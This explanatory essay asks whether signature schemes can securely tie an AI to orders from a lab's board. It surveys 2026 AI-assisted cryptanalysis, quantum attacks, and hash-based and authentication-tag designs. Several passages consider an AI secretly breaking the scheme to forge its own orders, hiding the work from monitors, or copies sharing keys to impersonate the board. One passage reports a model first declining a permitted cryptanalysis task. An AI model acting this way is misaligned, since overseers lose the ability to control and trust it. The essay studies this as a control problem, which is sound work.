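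Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (2026) explains that mathematicians use the term "galactic algorithms" for methods that beat others only on impossibly large inputs. It applies the term to a quantum attack that Anthropic published in November 2026. The attack targets some newer schemes and is slower than older attacks at the key sizes people use.

### The assumptions that fell in October 2026

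AI systems refuted several long-standing hardness assumptions within a month, but ordinary signature schemes don't depend on any of them.

The first two conjectures to be refuted concerned problems that computers could already solve in polynomial time. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given integers add up to zero. Researchers conjectured that this takes roughly n² steps, as MIT's *6.890 Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (2014) explains, and used the conjecture to argue that many problems in geometry are equally slow to solve. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and researchers conjectured that it takes roughly n³ steps. On 5 October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams released algorithms that take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. An Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea, according to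 the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*.

These improvements matter because researchers had believed that the exponents couldn't be improved, but their practical effect is tiny. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the work on a billion numbers, and the input would have to reach about 2^1250 numbers before it halved the work. The improvements don't affect signatures, whose security requires that forging take more than polynomial time, because nobody thought that solving either of these problems did. A small field called fine-grained cryptography builds on problems of this kind, but it aims only to make an attacker do somewhat more work than an honest user, which wouldn't protect an AI's instructions.

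The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is more relevant here. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999 for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition joins at most three variables with "or", such as "A or not-B or C". With n variables, there are 2^n ways to assign values. By August 2026, methods faster than trying them all had reduced the time to about 1.307^n, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026). Under ETH, the time grows at least as fast as c^n for some fixed c greater than 1, whatever the method.

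On 26 October OpenAI published an algorithm from one of its models that disproves this. Aaronson describes its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the running time eventually falls below c^n for every c above 1. Within hours, Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Both came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. According to *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, on the Czech news site Root.cz, OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but that bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the news on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, under the title "The Exponential Time Refutation".

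The new running time is still far above any polynomial, so P versus NP stays open, and the refutation gives no general way to win the forgery game. It doesn't give a faster attack on a typical key either. To use the new algorithm, an attacker would have to express the search for a valid signature as a 3-SAT problem, with a variable for each elementary operation in the signature check. Suppose there are a million variables, a round number chosen for illustration, and take Aaronson's formula literally, with natural logarithms and no hidden constants. The algorithm then needs about 10^117,000 steps, and the old 1.307^n method would take about as long, while trying every possible 256-bit secret key takes only about 10^77.

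In theory, the result would weaken a scheme whose check takes a number of operations proportional to the key length. Forging would then take less than exponential time, so users would need longer keys. In most schemes, the number of operations grows faster than the key length, and a scheme can be unforgeable without being exponentially hard to break. For example, factoring takes less than exponential time, but people have used RSA for decades by choosing long keys.

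Specialists read the result in much the same way. Impagliazzo told AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that it poses no security threat at present, but that extensions of it might require stronger encryption. According to Tamindir's Turkish report *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Ryan Williams of MIT asked OpenAI, among his first questions, whether the result affected encryption, and the company said it had checked and was reasonably confident that no encryption was broken. The same report notes that Anthropic's paper explicitly draws no conclusion about solving formulas in practice. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method in practical SAT programs.

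### How much to trust the assumptions that remain

The refutations do weaken a common argument for trusting signatures, that many able people have tried for decades to break the underlying problems and failed. That was also true of 3SUM and shortest paths. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow defended using several unproved assumptions, including a stronger form of ETH. He granted that nobody could be completely confident in them but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. The stronger form was refuted ten years later, along with ETH itself.

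Not all experts had believed it, though. Williams had publicly doubted ETH for years and told AFP that he felt vindicated. The refuted assumptions were also unusually precise. They specified how fast the best algorithm could be, so a slightly faster one was enough to refute them. The assumption behind signatures has a much wider margin, because a forger has to cut the running time from exponential or nearly exponential to polynomial. The loss of an exponent of 2 therefore doesn't imply that hardness assumptions in general are about to fail.

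The timing of the ETH result is more worrying for the lab. Both companies date their discovery to 16 October, ten days before they told the public. During those ten days, almost everyone relying on a widely used assumption had no way to know it was false. Two separate models found the refutation on the same day, so a lab also can't assume that only the first to find a new method of attack will know about it.

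The AI companies' silence about cryptography is hard to interpret for a similar reason. OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results in early October, and Aaronson found it extremely conspicuous that none were about cryptography. His sources told him that the companies had discreetly begun testing whether their models could break important cryptographic schemes. If a company would hesitate to publish a serious break, not finding one on its list is weak evidence that none exists.

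Some of the year's results point towards hardness instead. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved Valiant's conjecture (VP ≠ VNP), an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table, the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant is ad − bc. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the table.

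This is one of the field's very few proofs that a problem is hard. It still doesn't protect a signature, because a forger can work directly on bits instead of using only additions and multiplications. The theorem is also about the worst case, and it doesn't supply the hard problems with known answers that the board needs.

### Two expectations about P versus NP

After that week's results, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off (Root.cz, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). The article describes it as especially significant that many of the new results come from a common mathematical framework based on the geometry of tensors. Since this framework has already solved several problems, it may solve more.

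Fortnow took the opposite view on 3 December. He believes that P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network with every possible setting of its weights, and he sees no good way to show that. One reader replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months or days, and that Fortnow is therefore in effect predicting that human mathematicians would fail for centuries.

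The reader has a point, though neither man's expectation is much more than an informed guess. Fortnow himself wrote in November that less than five years earlier he had failed to imagine AI models finding proofs and not just filling in their details. After such a surprise, it is hard to be sure about a whole lifetime. But a new framework can also stop short of the hardest problem, and success with additions and multiplications may not carry over to programs that can do anything with bits.

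The two agree that P ≠ NP and disagree about when somebody will prove it, so it matters less than it might seem which of them is right. A proof would rule out the general attack that recovers a signature digit by digit, but it would leave Heuristica and Pessiland possible, and signatures exist in neither. The board would want a much stronger result, that forging under its own scheme, with keys of the size it uses, takes more steps than any attacker could perform. Nobody is close to proving that for any practical signature scheme.

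A proof that P = NP would be a greater shock, but it might change little at first. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha, formerly of the US standards agency NIST, says in Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) that almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. Fortnow also says the algorithm could be too slow ever to use. If it were fast, however, the board couldn't protect itself by switching signature schemes, because the digit-by-digit attack works against any scheme whose check is public and quick to run, and those properties made a key attractive to begin with.

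## How signature schemes have been broken, and what quantum computers and AI add

The digit-by-digit attack would work on every signature scheme, but only if P equals NP. The attacks people have found are narrower, and each exploits a pattern in the mathematics of a particular scheme or family of schemes. Together, they are the best evidence on how far to trust the third premise.

### Factoring 3233 by finding a period

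No machine can yet run the most famous of these attacks, which uses a quantum algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. The algorithm factors whole numbers in polynomial time, which would break RSA. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which works through the method for real key sizes, explains that the algorithm gets the factors indirectly, by finding a period. A period is the number of steps after which a repeating sequence starts again.

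The small RSA modulus, 3233, shows how a period gives away the factors. Start with 3 and keep multiplying by 3, each time keeping only the remainder on division by 3233. The sequence begins 3, 9, 27, 81, 243, 729, 2187, 95, 285. At step 260 it reaches 1 for the first time, and then it repeats. So the period is 260, and

3^260 mod 3233 = 1.

Half the period is 130, and 3^130 leaves a remainder of 794 when divided by 3233. So 794² leaves a remainder of 1, which means 794² − 1, or 793 × 795, is a multiple of 3233. Since 3233 divides neither 793 nor 795, each shares one prime factor with it. Euclid's algorithm finds each factor in two divisions, giving 61 for 793 and 53 for 795.

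Some starting numbers fail. With 2, the period is 780, and 2^390 leaves a remainder of 3232. The two numbers to test are then 3231, which shares no factor with the modulus, and 3233, which is the modulus itself, so neither reveals the modulus's prime factors. At least half of all starting numbers work, so an attacker can try another.

An ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding the period, which for a modulus of six hundred digits is as hard as factoring. For 3233, a quantum computer could use 24 quantum bits, or qubits, to hold the exponent, enough for 16,777,216 values. It puts these qubits into a combination of all the exponents and computes the matching power of 3 for each. Measuring the exponent now would give only a random number, so the machine first applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform, which makes most of the possible results cancel out. The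 results that remain likely are close to multiples of 16,777,216/260. Suppose the measurement gives 451,694. Dividing by 16,777,216 gives about 0.026923, and the only fraction close enough to that with a denominator below 3233 is 7/260, so the period is 260.

Elliptic-curve signatures such as ECDSA can be broken with the same idea. The public key is a point on a curve, which the owner makes by adding a fixed point to itself *k* times, where *k* is the secret key. The sum of *a* copies of the fixed point and *b* copies of the public key stays the same if *a* increases by *k* and *b* decreases by 1. This shift is a period in two variables, and finding it reveals *k*.

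### How large a machine it would take

Qubits make so many errors that a useful machine would need many physical qubits to imitate each reliable one. Estimates of the total needed to factor a 2048-bit RSA modulus have dropped quickly. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) traces the drop from Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå's 20 million qubits in 2021 to Gidney's figure of under one million in May 2025. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (February 2026) lowered the estimate to below 100,000 with a more compact method of error correction. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026) puts it at about 23,000, using an unusual kind of qubit.

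| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2021 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, May 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Pinnacle, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | a month |
| Pinnacle, more qubits | RSA-2048 | 400,000 | a day |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 23,000 | 3.14 days |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | secp256k1, a 256-bit elliptic curve | at most 30,000 | an hour |

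The lowest published estimate for running Shor's algorithm may be as few as 10,000 atomic qubits. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper by Madelyn Cain and colleagues that has this figure in its title.

Much of this drop comes from assuming better hardware. The cat-qubit estimate assumes that one of the two main kinds of error never happens. Pinnacle requires each qubit to connect to ten others, and *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects that Pinnacle's codes lack extensive simulations and fast decoders. It describes a flat chip with half a million qubits, each connected to four neighbours, as a more feasible way to break 256-bit elliptic curves. Such a chip would be a much larger version of processors that Google has demonstrated. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, had 105 qubits.

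AI has begun to contribute to quantum attacks too. The November paper on RSA-2048 used language models to search for more efficient quantum circuits. The resulting design needs under a billion Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation, compared with 2.7 billion in the 2021 design.

Governments have set dates for replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, and the rest by 2035. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports that Britain wants initial plans by 2028, high-priority systems moved by 2031 and everything finished by 2035.

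Replacing signature schemes is slightly less urgent than replacing encryption, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer exists, while a forged signature is useful only if somebody still accepts that kind of signature. An AI with an RSA key written into its goal would still accept RSA signatures, so the lab's risk depends on how long the AI will go on trusting the key.

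### Grover's algorithm and hash functions

Shor's algorithm needs a repeating pattern, and nobody has found a useful one in a modern hash function. The main quantum attack on hashes is a general search method that Lov Grover published in 1996. It finds one item among N possibilities in about √N steps.

In quantum mechanics each possible result has an amplitude, and squaring its size gives the probability of seeing that result. Grover's search starts by giving each of N possibilities an amplitude of 1/√N. At first, each step raises the amplitude of the correct one by about 2/√N, so it takes roughly 0.8 × √N steps to bring it close to 1. Against the toy RSA scheme with hashing, a forger who needed a few thousand ordinary guesses would need only about 45 of Grover's steps.

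For a 256-bit hash, a quantum computer reduces the search from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128. At a billion steps a second, that would still take around 10^22 years, and a hundred such machines would be only ten times as fast as one. Doubling the length of the hash restores the original margin. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in the 1990s that no quantum method can search much faster if it can only test possibilities. To do so, an attacker would have to find a pattern in the hash function.

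### Rainbow and SIKE

Shor's algorithm led the US standards agency NIST to start collecting post-quantum schemes in 2016. Some of them turned out to be weak against ordinary computers.

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, hid its secret in a system of quadratic equations. It was a finalist in NIST's competition when Ward Beullens published an attack on it in February 2022. The attack recovered the secret key for Rainbow's smallest proposed size in about 53 hours on a laptop. SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on a shared secret, had reached the fourth round when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest version that summer, in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, before SIKE existed.

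The mathematics that broke SIKE had already been published when experts reviewed the scheme and failed to find the attack. Hardly anyone knew both the mathematics and the cryptography well enough to connect them, whereas language models are trained on much of the literature in both.

### The symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a post-quantum signature scheme that uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In two dimensions, for example, you can reach every grid point on squared paper by combining the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1), or by combining (5, 3) and (3, 2). If you publish only the second pair's squared lengths (34 and 13) and dot product (21), you are still describing the same square grid, though this isn't obvious from the numbers.

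In two dimensions, anyone can remove the disguise by subtraction. The difference between the two steps has a squared length of 34 − 42 + 13 = 5, and three more subtractions give a pair of perpendicular steps of length 1. In HAWK, the public key is a table of such numbers for a grid with hundreds of dimensions, and the secret key is the set of steps the numbers were computed from. Subtraction doesn't work in that many dimensions, and nobody knows a fast method that does.

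Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The weakness involves a symmetry of a lattice, or automorphism, which is a movement that puts every point on top of another, like turning squared paper by 90 degrees. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient way to find a certain kind of symmetry in a disguised lattice would allow an attack. Mythos found such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice, which the earlier work hadn't shown to be possible.

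The model ran as several agents with access to published papers and mathematical software. One agent dismissed the key idea too early, a second worked out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice about project management. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

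The attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key of HAWK-256, the smallest size, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. It still takes exponential time, and larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack. But users would have to double the key size to restore the old level of security, and small size had been HAWK's main selling point. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition the next day.

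In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, Leo Ducas, one of the designers, says that three or four attacks before this one had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had been working on an attack with a colleague, thinks only one modest step was missing. A human reached similar results later the same week. Ducas adds, fairly, that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction, though that doesn't make anyone's signing key safer.

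### What else the models can break

Anthropic's second result was a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. AES is not a signature scheme, but it has been studied more than almost any other algorithm. The full version scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how attacks develop. Mythos made the best attack of its type on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, mainly by removing the need to guess one of 256 values. The attack is still useless in practice because an attacker would have to get the key's owner to encrypt about 2^105 chosen inputs.

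How Mythos reached this result is more worrying than the result itself. It first declined to try, writing that AES was too well studied to yield anything. After a few messages of encouragement, it worked for days and produced about a billion tokens of output. A lab that asked its AI only once and got no attack would have learned very little about what the AI could do. Mythos took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

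Mythos also found a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack needed 2^98 pairs of inputs and outputs, but the new one needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted inputs and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

These are the successes of one company's best model on targets it chose. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture, with 191 tasks mostly based on schemes submitted to NIST competitions. In each task, an agent gets a scheme's source code and has to write a program that wins a security game, such as recovering a key or forging a message. The benchmark software then runs the program against fresh random keys, so an agent can't pass just by describing a plausible attack.

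Five models each broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Some of these breaks could come from memory of published attacks, but Fluri and colleagues read the models' working and often found different methods. Of the 142 schemes with no known practical attack, each model broke between 6 and 12 at full strength. Two models independently recovered the full 128-bit key of SpoC, a scheme for encrypting and authenticating messages, and one found a mistake in the published security proof of KINDI, an encryption scheme. The test dates from July, and labs have since released stronger models.

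### Cheaper factoring without new mathematics

AI can also weaken a scheme by making an old attack cheaper. In September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number that had gone unfactored for decades. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Lu ran the number field sieve, the standard method, on graphics processors. AI coding agents helped write and tune the software. The work took about 4,900 processor-days, worth around $414,000, and the main stage was roughly ten times cheaper than with the best public programs. RSA-896, a slightly larger 896-bit number, was factored about two weeks later with help from Claude.

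*New RSA number factored* puts the security level of RSA-260, an 862-bit number, at about 74 bits. The usual figure for RSA-2048 is 112 bits, and the 38-bit gap means about 275 billion times as much work. At Lu's prices, breaking a 2048-bit key would cost over $100 quadrillion. A tenfold saving closes only about 3.3 bits of the gap, so closing all of it would take eleven or twelve such savings, and good engineering alone won't threaten a normal RSA key soon.

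Researchers in San Diego and Nancy published a cleverer attack the same month. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* explains that it works on RSA without padding and cuts the work for a 2048-bit key from 2^112 steps to 2^90. The attacker must first get the device that holds the key to process billions of numbers the attacker chooses, which the forgery game allows in its second step. The board's device would be safe if it hashed and padded every message and signed only after a vote. But the researchers did their work on commercial security modules, the kind of hardware a careful lab might buy.

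### A quantum attack on the replacements

HAWK was only a candidate, but ML-DSA, the signature standard that NIST recommends for most purposes, also rests on lattices. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack that targets the family of problems ML-DSA is based on. The company had shown the work privately to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier.

ML-DSA uses structured lattices, whose algebraic regularity makes keys shorter and computations faster. Cryptographers knew that this regularity might also help an attacker, but the best practical attacks had not used it. The new attack does, and when the number of blocks in the lattice (its rank) is fixed, its running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each block. This makes the attack slower than a polynomial-time one but far faster than an exponential-time one.

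When only the paper's title was public, Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that these structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, though he expected the attack itself to be impractical. The full paper showed that the attack's running time also grows exponentially with a power of the rank. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes an update in which Aaronson says the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether somebody can improve this scaling.

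The rank matters a great deal for ML-DSA, which fixes n at 256 and raises the rank to get more security. If the attack took n^(log n) steps, with logarithms to base 2, it would need 256^8, or 2^64, which would be alarming. But the rank multiplies that exponent. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of 21 cryptographers, estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations on the smallest version of ML-DSA, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still out of reach.

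CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack in the near future, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reach the sizes people use. It still recommends moving to the new standards, because breaking RSA or elliptic curves would take far smaller quantum computers. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) similarly tells people who already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, since a rushed change is more likely to cause a mistake. Anthropic's other papers that day were better news for defenders because they strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which make slower schemes but give an attacker less structure to exploit.

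### Mistakes in the mathematics and mistakes in the software

Most attackers don't attack the mathematics. An expert in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* says that even bad cryptography is rarely attacked directly, because the software around it is an easier target. The bug that let Java accept a blank signature, for example, was in the software.

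The two kinds of mistake need different repairs. If the lab finds a bug in its signature checker, it can patch the program and keep the board's key. If somebody finds a fast way to recover secret keys, even a correct checker will accept forgeries made with a recovered key, so the lab has to change the key and probably the scheme. Gates and careful programming can reduce the danger from bugs, but not the danger from key recovery.

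Judged by published attacks up to early December 2026, the main standard signature schemes stand as follows:

| Scheme | What it rests on | Against ordinary computers | Against a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2048 bits or more, with padding | Factoring | No practical break | Broken by Shor's algorithm |
| ECDSA on the curve P-256 | Elliptic curves | No practical break | Broken by Shor's algorithm |
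| ML-DSA | Structured lattices | No practical break | No practical break, but less confidence since November |
| FN-DSA (chosen by NIST for standardisation) | Structured lattices | No practical break | No practical break, but less confidence since November |
| SLH-DSA | Hash functions | No practical break | Weakened slightly by Grover's algorithm |

There may also be unpublished results. In a joint statement on 2 December, the US National Security Agency and two other government bodies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, though with no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The statement didn't name the systems (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*). The blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes the warning to unpublished findings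 at both OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers. The next day Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256. A lab choosing a key this month would be wise to avoid P-256 too, although the announcements don't prove that it has a weakness.

### Who finds the break first

On an optimistic reading of this record, HAWK failed before anyone relied on it, which is the purpose of a public competition. If AI can review every candidate as thoroughly as Mythos reviewed HAWK, weak schemes will fail early and the survivors will deserve more trust than anything people have used before. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) points out that cryptographers plan for their schemes to become obsolete, and that weakening an assumption is very different from breaking a deployed system. On this reading, the system worked as intended in November, though there was some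 unnecessary panic.

This account works well when the people running the AI want to publish, but the lab's argument also has to cover an AI that finds a break and keeps it secret. Because the signature check is public, such an AI could run Verify in private and know that a forgery will work before showing it to anyone. This is an unusual advantage over other attackers, who may have to test an attack on the real target. The AI would also need to break only the scheme its own lab uses, while reviewers have to look at all of them.

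At present, an AI would struggle to break a signature scheme unnoticed. The HAWK attack took 60 hours of recorded work by several agents, and the AES attack took a billion tokens, which is a lot of text to hide from anyone who is looking. Outside reviewers also have similar models. A human matched the HAWK result within days, and two companies' models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day. As long as the AI that obeys the key is about as capable as reviewers' tools, a break probably won't stay secret for long.

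Both protections weaken if the AI becomes much more capable than other models. It might do in an hour what took Mythos 60, and might do most of it without writing anything down. Nobody outside would have a comparable model to repeat the search. The third premise could then be false for months while every published table still listed the scheme as unbroken, and only the AI whose obedience depends on the scheme would know.

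## Credentials that need fewer assumptions, and replacing a key before it fails

A lab worried about a secret break can look for a signature scheme that has less mathematical structure for attackers to exploit. Shor's algorithm and the attack on HAWK both exploit mathematical patterns. Hash functions are a more promising basis for signatures because their designers try to leave no such patterns.

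### Signing with a list of secrets

The oldest signature scheme needs only a one-way function. In a note on *Constructing Digital Signatures from a One Way Function*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport recalls immediately proposing a solution when Whitfield Diffie told him about the problem of signing documents around 1975.

Suppose the board has four possible orders, which it writes as 00, 01, 10 and 11. It picks four secret random numbers, one for each possible value of each digit, applies a one-way function to each number, and publishes the results. A real scheme would use a hash function, but to keep the arithmetic small, the function in this example squares a number and takes the remainder after dividing by 3233.

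| | Secret number | Published number |
|---|---|---|
| First digit is 0 | 1204 | 1232 |
| First digit is 1 | 877 | 2908 |
| Second digit is 0 | 2950 | 2497 |
| Second digit is 1 | 314 | 1606 |

To sign the order 10, the board releases 877 and 2950. The AI squares them, takes the remainders, 2908 and 2497, and finds that they match the published numbers for a first digit of 1 and a second digit of 0. A forger who wants to sign 11 now has 877 but still needs a number whose square leaves a remainder of 1606. In this toy version, the forger can soon find one by trying every number from 1 upwards. With a 256-bit hash, the search would take about 2^256 guesses.

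The board can safely use this key only once. If it later signs 01, it releases 1204 and 314, and all four secrets are public. Anyone can then sign 00 or 11. A full-sized version hashes each order to 256 bits and needs 256 pairs of secrets, so each order needs its own 16-kilobyte public key.

### Trees of keys

Ralph Merkle found a way to replace many one-time public keys with one short number. Suppose the board makes eight keys. It hashes each public key, hashes the results in pairs to get four numbers, and continues until one number remains, called the root. The AI stores only the root. When the board signs with the third key, it also sends that public key and three hashes: one for the fourth key, one covering the first and second, and one covering the fifth to eighth. The AI uses these to recompute the root and compares the result with the stored one. With a million keys, each signature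 needs only twenty such hashes.

The signing device must keep a record of which keys it has used. If an engineer restores it from an old backup, it may use a key twice, with the result just described. SLH-DSA, the scheme in NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), needs no such record because it has so many keys that the device can pick one by hashing the message. The version with the smallest signatures has 2^63 of them. Nobody could build a single tree that large, so the scheme uses seven layers of small trees, each with 512 one-time keys. Each key in the top tree signs the root of a tree in the layer below, and so on down. The device computes all its secrets from one short seed, so it can rebuild only the seven trees it needs for each signature.

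Two messages will occasionally select the same bottom key, so these keys are designed to tolerate a few uses. Each key has 14 sets of 4,096 secrets. The message's hash supplies 14 numbers, each of which selects one secret to release from its set. A forger needs a message whose 14 numbers all point to secrets already public. After two signatures with the same key, each forgery attempt succeeds with a probability of at most (2/4096)^14, or 2^-154.

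The public key is 32 bytes long and a signature is 7,856 bytes. According to NIST slides from 2025, making a signature takes 2.2 million hash calls, or about 0.2 seconds. One key can sign 2^64 messages, far more than any board needs. *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026) proposes versions with smaller signatures and a limit of 2^24 signatures per key, enough for about 460 years at a hundred orders a day. But a board that signs a few orders a day doesn't need to save space, so it would do better with the most conservative version, whose signatures are still only about 30 kilobytes.

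### What SLH-DSA still assumes

NIST bases the security of SLH-DSA on the "presumed difficulty" of finding an input that gives a chosen hash, along with several related properties. This assumption is unproved, but by Rompel's theorem it is close to the weakest one that any signature scheme can rest on. The theorem doesn't identify a one-way function, so the lab has to rely on a particular family of hash functions, either SHA-2 or SHAKE.

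Attacks on older hash functions have mostly produced collisions, pairs of inputs with the same output. NIST believes that collisions in SLH-DSA's internal functions wouldn't let anyone forge signatures. This protection disappears if the lab hashes an order first and gives the device only the hash, as in Chepuri and Srivastava's robot design. An attacker who could find collisions might prepare a harmless order and a harmful one with the same hash, get the board to sign the harmless one, and attach that signature to the harmful one. So the lab should give the device the whole order.

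AI has made little published progress against hash functions. Anthropic reported in July that Mythos had improved attacks on two of them, SHA-1 and Poseidon, by less than a factor of ten. SLH-DSA uses neither, and a tenfold saving would hardly reduce a margin of 128 bits or more. The experiments were preliminary, though, and Anthropic hoped to improve on the results.

The signing device remains a weak point. NIST warns that a device may leak its secrets through side effects such as power consumption, or when an attacker makes it malfunction. A malfunction is especially dangerous with one-time keys because it could make the same key sign two different messages.

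### Tags that no amount of computing can forge

An attacker with unlimited computing power could forge signatures in SLH-DSA and every other scheme described so far. An authentication tag, which is a number computed from the message and a secret shared by the sender and the checker, can resist even that attacker. The sender computes the tag, and the checker computes it again and compares the two results.

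Wichs and Dippel (2017), in *Perfect Secrecy and Statistical Authentication*, give a simple example. The secret is a pair of random numbers, a and b, and the tag for a message m is

tag = a·m + b mod p,

where p is a prime. Take p = 101, a = 7 and b = 23. For the message 10, the tag is 7 × 10 + 23 = 93.

Suppose a forger sees this message and its tag and wants to send the message 11 instead. The forger knows that 10a + b leaves a remainder of 93. Each of the 101 possible values of a fits with exactly one b, such as a = 0 with b = 93, a = 1 with b = 83, or a = 7 with b = 23. The tag gives the forger no reason to prefer any of these pairs.

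The tag for 11 is 11a + b, which is the tag for 10 plus a. So it is 93 if a is 0, 94 if a is 1, 100 if a is 7, and 0 if a is 8. Each of the 101 possible tags is correct for exactly one value of a, so any guess has a 1 in 101 chance of being right. The same is true of every other message, because 101 is prime. A faster computer doesn't help, since the forger has already worked out everything the first tag reveals.

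With a prime of about 128 bits, the chance is about 1 in 2^128. Wichs and Dippel point out that it can never be zero, because some tag is always correct.

The pair can safely tag only one message. If the board also tags 11, the forger sees 100, subtracts 93 to get a = 7, and finds b = 23. Mark Wegman and Larry Carter, in *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981), found a way to tag many messages with less key material. Here, that means keeping a and changing b each time. If b is 58 for the message 11, the tag is 77 + 58 = 135, which leaves 34. The forger then has two equations with three unknowns, and every value of a still fits.

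Each message still uses up one new secret number. The lab can easily supply enough of them, since a million orders with 128-bit tags need about 16 megabytes of secrets. Deciding where to keep the checker's copy is much harder.

### When the AI checks its own orders

If the AI checks the tag itself, it has to know that a is 7 and b is 23. It can then compute 7 × 11 + 23 = 100, the correct tag for an order the board never gave. If a thousand copies of the AI share these secrets, any of them can send the others orders in the board's name.

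A public-key signature avoids this only while the AI's computing power is limited. No design can remove that condition if the AI runs an ordinary check itself, because it can repeat the check privately as often as it likes and try every possible tag or signature until one passes. For tags modulo 101, this takes at most 101 attempts.

The lab can restore the stronger guarantee by moving the check to a separate device. The device holds the secrets, receives each message with its tag, returns yes or no, and limits the number of attempts. With 128-bit tags and a million attempts, the chance that a forger ever succeeds is about 3 × 10^-33, and no discovery in mathematics can raise it. The third premise can then be proved, as long as the secrets stay secret.

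But the AI now has to trust the device. The AI receives a single bit, and anyone who controls the wire can send it a 1. The device could sign its answers, but the AI would have to check those signatures, so the guarantee would again depend on forgers having limited computing power. The AI also can no longer confirm the result by doing the arithmetic itself, which was the main appeal of a key.

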